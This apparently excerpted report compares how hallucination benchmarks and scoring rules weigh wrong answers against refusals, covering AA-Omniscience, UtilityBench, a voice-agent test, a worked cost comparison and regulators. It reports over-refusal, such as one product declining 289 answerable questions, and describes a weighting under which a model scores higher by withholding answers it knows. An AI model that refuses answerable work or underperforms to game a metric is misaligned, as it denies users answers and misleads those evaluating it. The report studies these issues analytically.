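Google's product has the highest accuracy, but it falls to second place once wrong answers are penalized at all, and to last at k = 9. It declined only about 0.2 percent of questions, compared with 3.3 percent for OpenAI's product and 11.1 percent for CustomGPT.ai's. The products were 97 to 98 percent accurate on the questions they answered. At k = 4, the only statistically significant difference between them was OpenAI's lead over CustomGPT.ai. The same OpenAI model without documents scored −1.93 because it got more than half the questions wrong.

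Part of the reordering comes from a second scoring rule. The document did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, and the researchers wanted the products to decline them. In the four penalty columns, they counted any answer to these questions as an error, even a correct one. Google's product answered 53 out of 54 times, OpenAI's 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times.

If correct answers to those 18 questions counted as correct, Google's product would lead at k = 1, by about 0.94 to 0.93, and would stay ahead of CustomGPT.ai's at k = 9, by about 0.70 to 0.67. OpenAI's product would still lead at k = 4 and k = 9. The penalty alone is therefore enough to move Google's product out of first place, but not into last.

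The stricter rule makes sense for a company that wants answers only from its own files. A model may have learned a public fact that is missing from the documents, but it cannot have learned the terms of a private contract. The researchers expect that a product that never declines a question would invent those terms, though they did not test private documents. Google's product was right in 33 of its 53 answers to the 18 questions, or 62 percent. That is above the 50 percent threshold for k = 1 but well below the 80 percent threshold for k = 4, so at k = 4 it would have done better to decline these questions, even with all 33 right answers counted as correct.

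CustomGPT.ai's product mostly declined when its search came back empty. This is a sensible policy, but it would not have prevented most of the remaining errors. Outside the 18 questions, at least 98 percent of the wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai's and Google's products came with retrieved sources attached. (OpenAI's product does not report this.)

Under this policy, CustomGPT.ai's product also declined 289 times when the document contained the answer, which is about a tenth of the times it could have answered. The formula scores each of these refusals as zero, so it doesn't count the loss to the user.

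### AA-Omniscience and its two scores

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score, originally called the Omniscience Index and now the Net Score, is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The score runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. This is the penalty rule with k = 1, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. The models answer without tools, so their scores do not carry over to products that search for sources.

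The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often a user will get a wrong answer.

Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Its hallucination rate is 80 percent, because it gave wrong answers to 8 of the 10 questions it didn't answer correctly. Another model gets 10 right and 9 wrong and declines 81. Its rate is 10 percent (9 of 90), although it gave one more wrong answer than the first model and 80 fewer right ones.

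The current results follow the same pattern. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest Net Score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79 percent. These figures imply that it gets about 12 percent of questions wrong, more than half of the 21 percent it does not answer correctly. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8 percent. On the previous version of the test, *AA-Omniscience*, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1 percent. Models of this size store few facts, so they probably achieve low rates by declining to answer most questions.

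Two models can have the same main score even if one gives more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2 percent against 65.4) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6 percent against 63.6). The newer model gave about 1.8 percentage points more right answers and 1.8 points more wrong ones, so their main scores were the same. If each wrong answer had counted four times as much as a right one (k = 4), the newer model would have scored about −28 and the older one about −23. Users for whom mistakes have serious consequences would have been better off staying with Fable 5.

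Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns accuracy up to 10 points out of 100 in a broader ranking of models, and a low hallucination rate up to 5. Under this weighting, a model can score slightly higher by withholding an answer it knows. If a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 9, it earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate, or 10.04 in total. If it then answers one of those 9 questions correctly, it earns 8.0 and 2.0, or 10.0 in total. Its score falls because the same 12 errors now make up a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly.

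The best score on the test has risen quickly, from 4.8 at its launch in November 2025 to 67. At launch, only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted then that Anthropic led because its models hallucinated less, while OpenAI and xAI ranked well because theirs were more accurate. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise probably understates the improvement.

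### Giving each question its own cost

With a single k, a wrong film date counts as much as a wrong drug dose. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer, L. Half of the questions are answerable and come from 17 existing tests in areas such as medicine, law and programming. The other half call for a refusal, for example because they rest on a false premise or omit necessary information. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns one point, and a wrong answer loses L points.

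They also charge for unnecessary refusals, because the user still needs an answer and may turn to customer support or another system. If such a refusal costs C, a model should answer an answerable question when

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L)

If the penalty for an error is four points (L = 4) and there is no penalty for refusing, the confidence threshold for answering is 80 percent. A two-point penalty for an unnecessary refusal lowers the threshold to 40 percent. With that same refusal penalty, the threshold remains high, at 97 percent, when the penalty for an error is 100 points.

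Lei and colleagues used AI models to judge the relative harm of errors. They showed the models 18,750 sets of four questions and asked which wrong answer in each set would do the most harm, and which the least, if an ordinary adult relied on it. A statistical model turned these choices into a continuous scale. The comparisons can show that one error is worse than another, but not how bad either is relative to a correct answer. The researchers therefore set the median weight at 2, based on studies of monetary choices in which people weighed losses about twice as heavily as equal gains. The resulting weights range from 0.07 to 105, with an average of 5.1.

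They also set the penalty for an unnecessary refusal at 2, which is the median penalty for an error. On half of the questions, a wrong answer therefore carries no greater penalty than an unnecessary refusal. If one of these questions is certain to have an answer, a model should always guess, however likely it is to be wrong. This follows from the penalties the researchers chose and is not a finding about what users want.

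To check the AI judgments, 25 graduate students made the same kind of comparison on 1,500 of the questions. Their ranking correlated with the models' ranking at 0.71. This is reasonable agreement about which errors are worse, but it is little evidence of agreement about how much worse they are. People could agree that a wrong dose is worse than a wrong date but disagree about whether it is five or fifty times worse.

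Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with extended reasoning turned off. They converted each model's points to a score from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate on the answerable questions but came 14th overall. Gemini 3.6 Flash came first.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
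| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 22% | 3% | 62% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% | 16% | 23% | 92% | 0.823 |

Gemini would still earn more points per question than GPT-5.6 Sol if every error carried the same penalty, as long as that penalty was above about 0.7, far below the median of 2. Its advantage comes mainly from declining questions that have no answer. Such questions make up half of this test, but probably a much smaller share of what people ask a real product.

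The penalty for refusals also affects the ranking. The order of the 20 models barely changed when the researchers varied this penalty between 0.5 and 4. It began to change noticeably at 8 and changed substantially from 16 upwards, because a higher penalty favours models that attempt more questions. A penalty as high as 16 could be realistic if the alternative to a chatbot's answer is a long wait for a specialist.

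Models do not seem good at judging the stakes for themselves. In a test of four models, a hint about refusing raised all four scores. An instruction to consider the potential risk before answering worked better than the hint for one model and worse for the other three. Extended reasoning did not reliably help either. It raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on answerable questions from 61 to as much as 77 percent, but the model declined fewer of the unanswerable ones, and its overall score rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. MiMo V2.5 also became more accurate, but its overall score fell.

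### Severity weights for service calls

A simpler approach is to sort errors into a few categories and weight each one. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) does this for VoxParity, a test of AI agents that handle phone calls. In each of its 183 scenarios, the caller's words stay the same while the sound changes what the agent should do. For example, if a caller gasps for breath while asking for an inhaler refill, an agent that only processes the refill has missed a sign of an emergency. These errors are missed cues rather than hallucinations, but the same weights could apply to an agent that invents a fact.

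| What is at stake | Weight |
|---|---|
| Life and physical safety | 10 |
| Financial loss or fraud | 5 |
| Duty to a vulnerable customer | 4 |
| Privacy or compliance | 2 |
| Inconvenience | 1 |

Mangla multiplies this weight by a second weight for what the agent did. Carrying out the unsafe request counts as 1, and failing to act usually counts as 0.5. A needless protective step counts as 0.2, and a clarifying question or a transfer to a person counts as 0.1. Processing the gasping caller's refill therefore scores 10, while asking a question first scores 1.

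The severity weights hardly affected the ranking. When Mangla replaced them with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the 28 systems stayed in the same order. The penalty for not deciding had more effect. Counting only unsafe actions, or counting a clarifying question as half an error, rearranged the middle of the ranking.

A clarifying question receives a tenth of the full penalty, which seems too little when someone cannot breathe, because the question delays help. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni responded with a clarifying question on 73 percent of the calls that needed protective action. It had one of the three lowest risk scores even though it took the right action on only 9 percent of calls. Mangla lists this penalty among the ambiguities in the scheme.

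The comparison between volunteers and AI systems depended less on the weighting. On the calls they answered, about 20 volunteers had a lower risk score than any of the 28 systems under all nine weightings that Mangla tried. The volunteers had the advantage of knowing that the caller's voice would indicate the right action, but they did not see the written rules that the systems were given in many of the scenarios.

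### Likelihood multiplied by severity

Hospitals often weight a hazard by both likelihood and severity. A common method rates each from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers, so a rare but deadly hazard scores 1 × 5 = 5. With this method, a reviewer of AI-written medical notes would not treat a misspelled street name and an invented drug dose as the same kind of error.

Multiplying the ratings can mislead, though, because they are ranks rather than amounts. Suppose an invented dose rates 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, for a score of 5, while an invented follow-up appointment rates 2 and 3, for a score of 6. If each step on either scale represents a tenfold increase, the dose does ten times as much harm on average despite its lower score. UtilityBench avoids this problem because it weights errors proportionally, so an error weighted 20 counts as ten times as bad as one weighted 2.

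Some tests effectively treat any serious hallucination as total failure. In Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of AI agents on legal work, a document that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. But that document scores the same as a blank one, so an agent that would otherwise fail the task loses no points by guessing.

### A worked comparison of the four products

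Comparing products requires combining the weights with how often errors happen and how often people miss them. The table does this by applying the expected-harm formula to invented figures.

| Product | Error rate | Missed and acted on | Cost of each | Harm per 1,000 outputs | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 10% | 50% | $40 | $2,000 | 67% |
| Code | 3% | 5% | $500 | $750 | 71% |
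| Planning | 5% | 30% | $200 | $3,000 | 86% |
| Customer support | 2% | 90% | $100 | $1,800 | 90% |

Question answering has the highest error rate and the highest exposure, with people missing and acting on 50 errors per 1,000 outputs. Planning does the most total harm because each of its 15 missed errors is five times as harmful as one in question answering. Code does the least total harm, even though its missed errors are the most harmful individually, because checks catch all but 1.5 of its 30 errors.

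The last column applies the k/(k + 1) rule, assuming that a correct output is worth $10 and a refusal costs nothing. A wrong answer from the support bot costs $90 on average, counting the tenth of errors that do no harm, so k is 9 and the threshold is 90 percent. Support ranks third in total harm but needs the highest confidence, because the threshold depends on the expected cost of each error and not on how many errors the product makes. The same model should therefore decline more readily as a support bot than as a coding assistant.

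If 1 percent of the missed code errors cost a further $100,000, perhaps because a developer installed a malicious package, the cost for code would rise by $1,500 per 1,000 outputs (1.5 × 1% × $100,000), from $750 to $2,250. Code would move from last place to second, and its confidence threshold would rise from 71 to 88 percent.

Such a loss would happen about once in 67,000 outputs, so a test of 1,000 programs would almost certainly not include one. If the share were 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent, code would tie with planning as the most harmful product. The ranking therefore depends on a difference that no ordinary test could detect. The average may also understate the problem for a small company, which could absorb many $40 mistakes but might not survive one $100,000 loss.

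The ranking also depends on whose losses are counted. The customer initially bears the $100 cost of a support error. If only one affected customer in ten complains and gets the money back, the company pays $180 of the $1,800, and support ranks last among the company's risks. Jake Moffatt had to take Air Canada to a tribunal to recover his loss, which most people would not do for $100.

Whether a company counts all the harm from errors or only its own payouts also affects how often it wants its bot to decline. Suppose the bot could halve its errors by passing an extra 100 questions in every 1,000 to staff. Total harm would fall by $900, so the change would be worthwhile if each transfer cost less than $9. A company that counted only its own payouts would save $90, so it would make the change only if a transfer cost less than 90 cents, and would probably let the bot keep answering.

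### How regulators and insurers weight errors

Regulators rarely use numbers like these. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary guidance for companies, calls hallucination "confabulation" and lists it among 12 risks of generative AI. Its general framework for AI defines risk by how likely an event is and how bad the consequences would be, as in the expected-harm formula. But NIST gives no values for either factor and leaves each organisation to decide how confabulation compares with the other 11 risks.

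The European Union's AI Act mainly sorts systems by use. It bans a few uses and places heavy duties on others, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. An ordinary customer support bot mainly has to make clear that it is an AI. Two products built on the same model, with the same error rate, can therefore face very different rules. The Act's categories reflect how serious a mistake could be, but not how likely people are to notice it. For example, they don't reflect that people act on 90 percent of the support bot's errors in the invented comparison.

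The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, treats hallucination as a compliance problem for its industry. According to PYMNTS, its 2026 oversight report also warns firms to develop procedures for AI agents that may act beyond what the user intended. This focus on agents fits the worked comparison, where planning does the most harm, but the warning doesn't show how much more dangerous an agent's error is than a chatbot's.

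PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, launched cover for losses from AI errors in May 2025 through a startup called Armilla. The policies cover court claims against a business by customers or others harmed by an underperforming AI product, so they weight errors only by harm that leads to a claim. An invented refund rule that costs a thousand customers $100 each might never produce a lawsuit, while one bad answer to a large client could. If insurers set premiums from past claims, they will rate a company as low-risk when its customers quietly accept false refusals.
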